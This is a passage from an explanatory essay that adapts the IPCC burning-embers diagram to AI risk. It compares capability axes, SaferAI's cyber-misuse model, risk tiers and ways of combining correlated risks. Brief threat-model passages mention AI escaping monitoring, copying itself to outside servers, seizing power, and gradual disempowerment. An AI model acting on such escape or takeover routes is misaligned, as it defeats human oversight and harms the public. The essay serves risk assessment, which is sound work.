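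The temperature axis has changed a little. The 2001 diagram measured warming from 1990, when the world had already warmed by about 0.6°C, so 2°C on that diagram is about 2.6°C on a current one. Researchers have also revised their estimates of past warming, but Marbaix and colleagues calculate that this would shift the 2014 thresholds by only 0.08°C, whereas several thresholds for the Reasons for Concern moved by roughly 1°C between the 2014 and 2022 reports.

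The influence of new authors is the hardest to rule out, because most of the 2007 team had not worked on the 2001 chapter and the evidence had changed too. Zommers and colleagues conclude that new research and a broader literature explain most of the movement, but they acknowledge that a full account would need further analysis. Several of them had helped make the judgments they were reviewing.

One of the 2001 authors, an environmental economist, later told an interviewer that the chart had ended up redder than the team had agreed because everyone was too exhausted to keep arguing. If this recollection is accurate, the placement of the colours depended partly on fatigue. It can't explain why later thresholds were even lower, because extra red would have lowered the 2001 thresholds.

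A direct test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could give a new panel only the studies available in 2001 and the definitions used then, and ask it to place the transitions. If the panel came close to the original thresholds, the change of authors probably did not cause the later fall. Repeating the exercise with the current definitions would show how much the wording matters. Panellists would find it difficult to set aside what they have learned since 2001, so the test would work best with scientists from neighbouring fields.

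### The dispute over the 2007 figure

The diagram nearly disappeared after its first appearance. The 2007 chapter updated the Reasons for Concern in words, and some chapter authors decided to redraw the diagram only late in the process. They offered it for the summary that governments had to approve in Brussels that April. Germany, Austria and Spain wanted it included, Switzerland called it too vague, and the United States proposed moving it to a later report. The summary appeared without it, and a group of mostly chapter authors published the diagram in a journal in 2009.

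Stephen Schneider, who had led the chapter, said that four countries dependent on fossil fuels had accepted the text but refused the figure because it was "too much of a judgment". He later named them as the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Mahony and Hulme give a more complicated account. The underlying chapter contained no version of the diagram, which gave governments a procedural objection. Time was also short, and some senior figures in the IPCC working group disliked the whole approach.

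Schneider replied that the 2001 diagram had also been a judgment, and that the new one only updated it. This is a good answer to the complaint about judgment, since the approved text contained judgments of the same kind, but it doesn't address the reasonable procedural objection that reviewers had not had the usual chance to examine the new chart in the chapter.

People can also use a diagram in ways they would not use a paragraph. In 2004 Schneider and Michael Mastrandrea took the temperature at which each of the five columns in the 2001 diagram began to turn red, and used these points to build a probability distribution for the threshold of "dangerous" climate change. They then estimated that stronger climate policy could cut the chance of crossing it from about 45 percent to nearly zero. Mahony and Hulme observe that this turned deliberately blurred colours back into precise points. Another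 problem is that the columns turn red at different temperatures mainly because they show different kinds of harm, so the spread between them does not measure uncertainty about a single threshold.

Mahony (2015), in *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity*, adds that people have used the diagram to argue both for and against a global threshold of danger. The blurred colours fit the argument against a threshold better, since they show risk building over a range of temperatures.

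Critics have also objected to the values that the diagram carries. Readers already associate red with danger, and a single global column hides the fact that the same warming may ruin one region and barely affect another. The IPCC has partly answered the second complaint by adding embers for particular regions. The paper presenting the 2009 version acknowledged that its judgments could be subjective, but Mahony and Hulme point out that outsiders still could not see how those judgments had been reached. That was a fair criticism of every ember before 2019, but it applies much less to the land and ocean reports, which published their methods and much of their evidence.

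### What the Marbaix dataset makes checkable

In 2025 Marbaix and colleagues published a database of the embers in IPCC reports since 2001, with a website for searching and redrawing them. Almost nine-tenths come from the sixth assessment cycle, whose first special report appeared in 2018. For earlier reports, the IPCC did not publish the numbers behind the colours, so the researchers measured them from the printed diagrams, with an error of about 0.1°C.

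With the numbers in one place, anyone can check whether a diagram matches its data. The researchers excluded one ember, on the ocean's uptake of carbon, from their analysis because the figures for one of its transitions appeared inconsistent. Readers can also follow a risk from one report to the next, although so far only the five Reasons for Concern have been assessed repeatedly.

The database also allows a partly independent check on those five. Marbaix and colleagues combined 121 embers for specific risks, and the results closely matched the columns for global aggregate impacts and for the distribution of impacts. The match may be partly luck, and many of the embers on both sides draw on the same IPCC authors and studies, but a poor match would have been a serious reason to doubt the columns.

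About 40 percent of transitions have high or very high confidence, and about 15 percent have low confidence. Most of the low-confidence transitions are those to very high risk, where there are fewer studies and no past cases to learn from. The evidence therefore tends to be weakest for the purple areas, which would probably worry a minister most.

Gaps in coverage are easier to see too. The regional chapters for Asia and for Central and South America have no ember diagrams. The Central and South America chapter included one in a draft but dropped it, citing difficulties with the elicitation method. A hurried reader may assume that a region without a column is safe, but many of the missing places are highly vulnerable.

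The database has numbers for every ember but full descriptions for only some, because many chapters did not explain each transition separately. Marbaix and colleagues write that some of the missing explanations may not be recoverable without a record of the experts' discussions. They want future authors to write a short explanation of each transition during the elicitation, while they still remember why they chose it.

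## A threshold diagram for AI: what could replace temperature

Coral reefs, heat deaths and ice sheets fit on one burning-embers diagram because the IPCC can plot all of them against global temperature. An AI version needs a different quantity on its vertical axis, and assessors have to choose it before they can draw one column for attacks on hospitals and another for job losses.

### What makes temperature usable

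Scientists measure temperature directly, and a degree means the same thing in every report. Temperature also drives most of the harms on the chart. It rises by only a few tenths of a degree per decade, so a diagram that takes years to prepare is still current when it appears. Climate modellers can project it under different emissions scenarios, so a reader who sees a column turn red at 2°C can look up when the world might reach that temperature.

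Temperature does not meet all four conditions perfectly. The oceans become more acidic because they absorb carbon dioxide, whatever the temperature, and the IPCC's 2019 ocean report used sea-level rise as the axis for its coastal columns. An AI axis with faults of this size could still be useful.

### Training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has a unit and a true zero, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But it predicts harm badly. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that set new performance records. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that the threshold could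 miss some very capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

A lower threshold would help only for a while. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and every colour on the chart would be in the wrong place. Assessors could correct for this by estimating how much algorithms have improved, but that would require measuring capability, which compute was supposed to stand in for.

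In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, called pretraining loss. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good results, such as solving a problem. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage, and perplexity is the same measure in another form. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's argument that developers should use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

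Loss reflects better algorithms, but it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This is a large omission. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored only 137.

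Loss can also change quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) shows that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since February. A projection of the older trend would have been wrong within months.

Developers could also manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch a trick this crude but worry about subtler ones. They still support limits on loss as one part of a plan to slow AI development, which demands less of the measure than using it as the axis of a risk diagram.

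### A general capability index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. The argument for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and still 0.68 for benchmarks from different subject categories.

Like the Fahrenheit scale, the index has no true zero. Epoch AI chose its units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150. Its intervals are less secure than Fahrenheit's because they depend on a statistical model that converts test scores into capability by assuming the scores follow an S-shaped curve. On a typical curve of this kind, a rise from 50 to 88 percent counts as twice as large a gain in capability as a rise from 27 to 50 percent. A different curve might fit the scores about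 as well and give different intervals. Epoch AI also refits the model when new results arrive, which can slightly change the scores of old systems.

A model with a high overall score isn't necessarily strong at any particular task. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166 but did not lead on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Highly specialised models can score low, so a system built only for hacking might sit near the bottom of the axis and still belong in the diagram's red zone.

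Even a score on one benchmark can hide a model's weakest performance. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models the same questions in several wordings, typically seven to ten. They called an ability reliable if the model answered every wording correctly, brittle if it answered only some correctly, and absent if it answered none correctly. Two models could both score 70 percent on 100 questions with very different results. The first might answer 70 questions correctly in every wording and always fail the other 30, while the second answers each question correctly in only seven of ten wordings.

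The second model is more useful to a criminal, who can see whether a break-in has worked and try again with different wording. Three different wordings would all fail only once in 120 cases. An employer might prefer the first model, because staff can learn which 30 questions to handle themselves. One average is therefore a poor guide to both misuse and job loss, since misuse depends more on the best a model can do and job loss depends more on how reliably it does it.

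Projecting the index is also difficult. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, observes that the best scores started to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. An assessor could extend either trend, but could not have predicted the acceleration from the earlier scores alone.

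### The length of tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A time horizon is easier to picture than an index score, and it has a true zero.

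The scale of a chart still depends heavily on which measure the assessor picks. When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point rise roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If that relation still held, the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would be about a ninefold increase in task length, so the same progress would look gradual on one axis and very steep on the other. Readers of a climate diagram can learn something from whether a risk transition spans half a degree or two. On an AI chart, the width would partly reflect the choice of scale, so the order of the thresholds is much safer to interpret.

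A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most employers, though it might be enough for a persistent attacker. Measurement gets harder as models improve, because to test a model on month-long tasks, someone has to devise those tasks and find out how long people need for them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports both the improvement and the growing difficulty of measuring it.

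### Autonomy and adoption

The autonomy people give a model may differ greatly from what it can handle. Ftrain quotes Anthropic's figures on Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of nearly five hours. In the company's coding tool, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because the time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, while turn length measures how long the model runs.

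The degree of autonomy that people grant AI systems is probably the best axis for loss of control. A system that needs approval for every action has few chances to escape. The axis would suit misuse badly, because a model needs no autonomy to explain how to make a weapon. Autonomy also lacks a unit. Permission to spend money and permission to change software are different freedoms, and neither is clearly greater. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a lab's AI research AI performs and how well staff oversee the lab's agents. Those measures are useful for a developer, but a hospital or a bank would need others. Any of these organisations could also change the permissions it grants overnight.

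Adoption, the share of firms or people who use AI for a given kind of work, is closer to the causes of job loss and overreliance. Researchers can measure it with surveys, and it usually changes more slowly than capability because firms have to reorganise their work. Adoption is nearly irrelevant to the risk of a catastrophic attack, because one criminal group may be enough to carry one out.

| Candidate | Measured? | Which harms does it drive? | Slow? | Can it be projected? |
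|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, but often secret | None consistently, as algorithms improve | No | Partly, from planned spending |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, on each developer's own data | None consistently, as later training adds ability | Not since early 2026 | Poorly |
| Capability index | Yes, on an arbitrary scale | Misuse, roughly | No | Poorly |
| Task length | Yes, with growing difficulty | Misuse and loss of control, roughly | No | Poorly |
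| Autonomy granted | Only in places | Loss of control | No | Hardly |
| Adoption | By survey | Job loss and other gradual harms | Fairly | Roughly |

No candidate does what temperature does, and the failure on speed may be the hardest to fix. The IPCC takes years to produce a report. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even this gap now seemed long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

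### From test scores to harm: the SaferAI models

An axis can be useful for one kind of harm even if it does not cover every harm. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a method that links test scores to a particular kind of damage. Murray and colleagues describe its six steps, with cyberattack as their main example.

The analysts begin by choosing scenarios. Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In one, for example, a criminal gang uses ransomware against hospitals. In their example, established lists of attackers, targets and attack types give 560 combinations, far too many to model. They drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence system, and keep those that are common in past incidents or that AI seems likely to change most.

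They then break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate. Expected annual harm is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

and the chance of success depends on a series of steps, such as getting into the network and moving through it undetected. More steps make each estimate easier and show where a defence would help. But too many steps can lower accuracy, because real attackers may find a route that the model leaves out, and experts may imagine different routes when they estimate different steps.

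The analysts next estimate a baseline, the risk with little or no use of AI, mostly from incident reports and past frequencies. An outside specialist reviews it. To test one reviewer, the team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. One person's success with three errors is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well reviewers would do with a less familiar threat.

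In the fourth step, the analysts pick a benchmark for each quantity. The benchmark needs to be relevant to the attack and still hard enough to distinguish the best models from one another. They rank its tasks by difficulty, using either existing data, such as how long the first human team took to solve each task, or a language model's ranking that experts then check.

The experts link task difficulty to harm. For each of roughly five tasks of increasing difficulty, they estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop the malware if it had full access to an AI system that could solve that task but none harder. A system "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, giving a range as well as a best guess, and the analysts interpolate between the answers.

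Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. It produces a spread of possible annual losses instead of one figure.

The questions assume that a model which solves a hard task also solves the easier ones. This may not hold if abilities are brittle, since a model might pass the hardest test and fail a simple one after a change of wording. Also, once the best models solve nearly every task, their scores can barely rise further. Analysts will then need a new benchmark and a new round of expert estimates, a problem the temperature scale doesn't have.

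### The cyber results and their spread

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method with two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. It estimates the proportional increase in expected harm due to AI and divides it among the factors in the model, separating the effects of a higher success rate, more attacks and a change in targets. A ratio is easier to defend than a sum of money because some errors in the baseline cancel out. If the analysts counted twice as many criminal groups as exist, the estimated losses with and without AI would both double, and the ratio would stay the same.

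In an invented example, 20 gangs each attack hospitals 50 times a year, 5 percent of attacks succeed, and each successful attack costs £2 million, so the expected loss is £100 million a year. Experts in this example expect a stronger AI system to raise the figures to 30 gangs, 100 attempts each, a 9 percent success rate and £2.5 million per success.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
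|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per gang | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | £2 million | £2.5 million | 1.25 |
| Expected annual loss | £100 million | £675 million | 6.75 |

Together, the changes raise the loss almost sevenfold, although none looks dramatic on its own. The number of attacks triples while the success rate less than doubles, so a test of hacking skill alone would miss most of the danger.

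The cyber paper reports how uncertain the total risk is and how much each factor contributes to that uncertainty. Suppose each of the four multipliers in the invented case could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the loss could plausibly be from about £170 million to £2.7 billion. If the experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI in general, all four errors are in the same direction, and the range widens to between £42 million and £10.8 billion. A published range is therefore reliable only if its assumption about shared errors is right.

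A single mistaken belief can cause such a shared error. If the experts overestimate how far success at solving hacking puzzles carries over to actual attacks, every estimate based on a puzzle benchmark will be too high.

Incident data could eventually narrow the range. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses barely move, the model clearly needs correcting. They write that there is little data so far on harm that investigators can link directly to AI.

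### Drawing the cyber column

With a spread of losses for each level of capability, an assessor can draw an ember almost mechanically. The vertical axis would show how long a skilled person needs for the hardest hacking task that AI available to criminals can reliably solve. The assessor would then choose the annual losses at which risk becomes moderate, high and very high, such as £200 million, £1 billion and £5 billion.

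A transition could begin where a quarter of the simulated losses exceed the threshold and end where three-quarters do. With invented results, the column looks like this:

| Hardest task solved | Middle half of simulated annual losses | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | £80–150 million | White |
| 2 hours | £150–300 million | White to yellow |
| 5 hours | £300–900 million | Yellow |
| 1 day | £700 million–£2.5 billion | Yellow to red |
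| 1 week | £2–7 billion | Red to purple |

This is more transparent than most climate embers. A reader who thinks £1 billion is too high a threshold for red can lower it and redraw the column without reconvening the experts. The width of each transition comes from the simulation, so a panel does not have to negotiate it.

The column also assumes today's defences. If every hospital installed reliable backups, red would start higher up. An assessor could add a second column that assumes much stronger defences, as the IPCC did with its coastal embers, but this would roughly double the time needed from experts.

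Measuring damage in money leaves out harm to patients. A second column for deaths would need its own estimates of deaths per attack, but it could use the rest of the same model.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies already set capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When tests suggest a model has such an ability, the developer's framework calls for stronger protection or a halt.

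A capability threshold triggers action, whereas an ember shows how risk builds both below and above any threshold. Murray and colleagues object that company thresholds measure the source of a risk but not the risk itself, which also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. In the invented case, two models with the same hacking skill could cause very different losses if one gang had access to the first and thirty had access to the second.

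Companies have a sensible reason to prefer the simpler method, because testing whether a model can complete a task is quicker than estimating how many criminals will use it and gives a clearer answer. But the answers are becoming less clear. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under the third of its safety levels, but judged that the company's process for making these decisions was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next major model.

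### Common risk tiers and the example of aviation

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a common standard. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) reports the results. A risk tier is a category of expected harm with responses set in advance, from content filters to a halt in development. Each system's tier would be assessed repeatedly, starting before training and continuing after release.

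This approach follows practice in nuclear power and aviation, where engineers estimate the likelihood and severity of each failure. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. At that limit, an aircraft flying continuously would have one such failure about every 114,000 years on average.

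That rule works because a flight hour is a natural unit of exposure, the harm is nearly always a crash, and engineers know most of the parts that can fail. In nuclear power, the method dates from a 1975 study of reactor safety that split accidents into smaller events and gave each a probability. Jackson and colleagues observe that this approach assumes experts can identify in advance the ways a system might fail, an assumption that fits general-purpose AI poorly. It is also unclear what would replace the flight hour. The number of conversations would be a poor measure of exposure, because a conversation about a pathogen can pose far more risk to the public than one about recipes.

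Caputo and colleagues recommend quantitative tiers where the evidence allows, which is most likely in cybersecurity. For other risks, they suggest tiers based on scenarios, with the full disaster as the highest tier and partial versions of it as the lower ones. They treat capability tests as a last resort.

The compromise is reasonable within each domain, but equal tiers in different domains need not carry equal risk, just as two red embers in the climate diagram need not be equally bad. Suppose tier 3 for cyberattack means an expected loss of £1 billion a year, and tier 3 for loss of control means that an AI system has copied itself to an outside server. Nothing in the definitions makes the second as bad as the first. They could share a tier because they call for the same response, such as halting release until outsiders have checked the safeguards. That is useful for a regulator to know,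 but a minister would be mistaken to read the shared number as equal danger.

Tiers based on expected harm in a common unit would come closer to equal risk. But they would put a 1 percent chance of a million deaths in the same tier as 10,000 certain deaths, and a government might reasonably treat the two differently. No common unit is available for damage to fundamental rights or to the supply of reliable information, which Caputo and colleagues consider inherently qualitative.

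### A second column for job loss

Murray and colleagues do not claim that SaferAI's method applies to diffuse risks that develop over time through cascading effects, and job loss is a risk of this kind. An assessor who wants a column for job loss therefore has to build it differently, and the arithmetic shows why capability is the wrong axis for it.

In a hypothetical country with one million customer-service workers, AI could do 60 percent of their work. Jobs disappear only where employers adopt AI, and only to the extent that they use the saved time to cut jobs instead of improving service or shortening hours. If 10 percent of employers adopt AI and half of the saved work becomes job cuts, the loss is 1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 30,000 jobs. A better model that could do 80 percent of the work would raise the loss to 40,000. If adoption rose to 70 percent with the original model, the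 loss would be 210,000.

Policy matters almost as much. Suppose that a wage subsidy and retraining within firms reduced the share of saved work that becomes job cuts from a half to a quarter. With thresholds of 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 jobs for moderate, high and very high risk, the assessor would draw two columns:

| Employers using AI | Jobs lost, little support | Colour | Jobs lost, strong support | Colour |
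|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 | White | 15,000 | White |
| 30% | 90,000 | Yellow | 45,000 | White |
| 50% | 150,000 | Red | 75,000 | Yellow |
| 70% | 210,000 | Purple | 105,000 | Red |

On a capability axis, all eight cells would sit at the same height because they share the same model. Their colours would mostly reflect the assessor's unstated guess about employers and governments. The limited evidence so far also suggests that outcomes depend on more than capability. Young Americans in exposed occupations have fared worse, while Danish data show almost no effect, although workers in both countries can use much the same AI systems.

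The obvious objection is that adoption follows capability. Employers have been slow partly because current systems make mistakes and need supervision. If an AI system could take over a whole job as easily as a new employee, at a tenth of the wage, most competitors might follow the first firm within a year or two. Capability and adoption would then rise almost together. This could well happen in occupations where the work is digital and customers do not mind AI. Elsewhere, licensing rules, notice periods and union agreements would still delay adoption, and a hospital, which needs reliability, may not replace its staff with a system just because its average score is high.

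The column has gaps of its own. It counts no new jobs, and, like a temperature axis, it hides how fast the change comes.

### Several diagrams with different axes

If no single axis works, assessors could draw several diagrams, plotting cyber misuse against hacking ability, loss of control against autonomy, and job loss against adoption. The IPCC's columns for sea-level rise are a precedent. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's proposal for pacing AI development also combines a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and AI's role in developing new systems.

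Separate axes make each column more accurate, but they prevent the comparison across columns that made burning embers useful. A reader of the climate chart can pick 2°C and compare the risks at that temperature. With separate axes, the same height could mean "AI solves day-long hacking tasks" in one column and "half of employers use AI" in another, and these may happen years apart and in either order.

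Shared scenarios would restore some of this. Assessors could write a few descriptions of, say, the year 2029, each with a value for every axis, and mark them on all the columns. In one scenario, criminals have AI that reliably solves day-long hacking tasks, and AI could do 80 percent of customer-service work, but only 10 percent of employers use it. The cyber column is between yellow and red, and the employment column is white, with 40,000 jobs lost. In another, AI solves only five-hour hacking tasks and could do 60 percent of customer-service work, but half of employers use it. The cyber column is yellow, and the employment column is red if workers lack strong support. The minister would learn that the more urgent problem depends on the scenario, which a single capability axis would hide.

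The scenarios would be partly guesses and would need frequent revision. Climate scenarios are guesses about human behaviour too, but climate modellers can calculate the warming from a given path of emissions. No comparable model connects spending on AI research to hacking ability, or hacking ability to adoption, so assessors would have to set each value separately and explain why the combination is plausible. Each diagram should therefore include its date, the benchmark version and the assumed defences or policies, and assessors should keep the old versions available. Otherwise, a reader in 2028 who sees a column turn red at a lower level than before could not tell whether the risk has grown or the test has changed.

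## Adding the risks up: dependence, interaction and weights

Separate diagrams don't show how bad the risks are together, which is the minister's harder question. The Delphi panel gave 18 of its 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Those chances add up to at least 180 percent, which can't be a probability. Calculating the chance that at least one of the risks causes a catastrophe requires knowing how far they depend on each other, which the panel never estimated.

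### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Suppose each of the 18 risks has exactly a 10 percent chance of happening. If they are independent, so that learning of one would not change an assessor's estimates of the others, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.9 to the 18th power, or 15 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 85 percent. If all 18 happen together or not at all, it is 10 percent.

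Without any assumption about dependence, an assessor can only set limits:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

The probability that at least one of several events happens is no lower than the largest single probability and no higher than the sum of all of them. For the 18 risks, these limits are 10 and 100 percent, a range so wide that it is almost no help to a minister.

Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer from their 18 figures that a catastrophe is highly probable, because they did not assess the joint probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. One reason to expect correlation, described in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), is that critical services that all rely on one AI model could fail together, and different models could share the same weaknesses. Another is that many of the risks become more likely if AI improves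 faster than expected.

A shared cause of this kind changes more than one total. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI progress outruns all safeguards. If it does, each risk has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, each has a 2.5 percent chance. The overall chance for each risk is still 10 percent.

| | Independent | Shared cause | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe | 85% | 49% | 10% |
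| Five or more | 3% | 18% | 10% |
| Expected number | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The shared cause makes a catastrophe less likely, but it makes five or more harms occurring together about six times as likely. A minister who has to keep hospitals and courts running may worry more about many harms at once than about a catastrophe.

Risks can also make each other less likely, so even 85 percent is not a firm upper limit. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead governments to regulate carefully, which would reduce other dangers.

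The simplest remedy is to ask experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, then check that the answer falls within the limits. Assessors can also ask how likely one risk would be if another had already happened. If experts give two risks a 10 percent chance each, but give the second a 40 percent chance once the first has happened, then the chance of both is 4 percent and the chance of at least one is 16 percent. But 24 risks form 276 pairs, so a panel could answer such questions only for the pairs that seem most closely linked.

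### Counting one event twice

These calculations also assume that each heading covers different events. An AI-aided bioweapon falls under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Suppose the bioweapon has a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the other events under the first heading have a 6 percent chance, and the other events under the second have 8 percent. Suppose also that at most one of them can happen. The headings then score 10 and 12 percent, which add up to 22. The true chance of a catastrophe is 18 percent, because the sum includes the bioweapon twice:

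P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Expected harm has the same problem. If the bioweapon would kill two million people, the expected number of deaths is 80,000, but a reader who adds up the figures under each heading will count 160,000. If a race between developers led to the release of the system, some experts may have counted the same deaths a third time under "competitive dynamics".

An assessor who wants a total should therefore add up scenarios instead of headings. Each scenario would have one probability and as many labels as apply. A reader could use the labels to find every scenario involving weapons, for example, while the total would include each scenario only once.

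### Harms that make each other worse

Even a perfect list of separate events can understate the total risk. Suppose a country's hospitals have 1,000 spare beds. A cyberattack on one region would send 700 extra patients to hospitals in other regions, and riots over unemployment would send 600. Either event alone leaves nobody without a bed, so a table with one row for each event would show no shortage. But if both happen in the same week, 300 patients go without.

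One risk can also cause another. In an example from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a race between companies leads one to spend less on security, its AI system leaks, and criminals get hold of it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls the later harms in such a chain second-order effects, such as political instability that follows mass unemployment. Chin notes that assessors often neglect these effects.

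*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) turns this idea into an argument with three premises. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse.

The first premise is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated power. This premise is the easiest to accept, since the argument needs only some of these harms to occur. The number of harms depends partly on how an assessor divides them, because disinformation spread on different days could be counted as separate harms. Bales asks only that the division be natural and useful.

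The next premise is that the harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. Bales argues that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can cause unrest and attempts to overthrow the government. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in Britain's health service. Rich people may be able to shield themselves from the damage and so have little reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. But some interactions help, as when an accident prompts regulation or AI makes governments more capable. Bales mentions these effects and sets them aside, which is reasonable when exploring how things could go badly but not when estimating how likely that is.

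The last premise, that the combined harm will permanently destroy humanity's prospects, is the weakest. Bales offers three routes: a few people or states gain lasting control, AI systems come to make most decisions with nobody in control, or a weakened society cannot stop AI systems from seizing power. Societies have recovered from very severe combinations of crises, so the argument needs a reason why the damage would be permanent this time. Lasting control by a small group is probably the best candidate. Bales claims only that the scenario deserves study and gives no probability, so an assessor can use the model to look for links between risks but not as a source of numbers.

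### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower danger, in which people lose influence over society without any AI system rebelling. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
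3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to command resources or even meet basic needs, perhaps permanently.

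To support the second step, Kulveit and colleagues point out that pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The treatment of pensioners is weak evidence that a state that needs nobody's labour would still look after its people. Governments look after pensioners, who do little paid work, largely because they vote, but pensioners live among workers whose taxes the government needs.

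Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and shows a society heading for disaster without serious opposition. People strike, protest and vote against changes that hurt them, and fear of advanced AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a strong objection to treating the six steps as a forecast, but it is less fair to the paper itself, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that pressure from each system would undermine resistance in the others, which is possible but far from certain.

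*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions the last step. If AI systems share people's aims and make better decisions, handing decisions over to them could be good, and refusing might be a grave mistake. Its rough guess is that this kind of disaster is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The argument about shared aims works only if the aims are those of people in general. An AI system that faithfully serves a company may help it replace its workers and lobby against their interests.

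Some of the drift may be measurable early. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If the people in those teams let the AI shape the values in their work, and the teams outcompete everyone else, important work could move away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

### What a table of separate risks misses

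Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit into a single row of a table of risks. Its parts would appear under job loss, concentrated power and overreliance, each perhaps at a moderate level, and no row would show their combined danger. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) finds a similar gap in a 2023 Anthropic policy, which counted a catastrophe only if it was "directly caused by an AI model". That definition could miss catastrophic damage from automation across many fields, where no single system is responsible.

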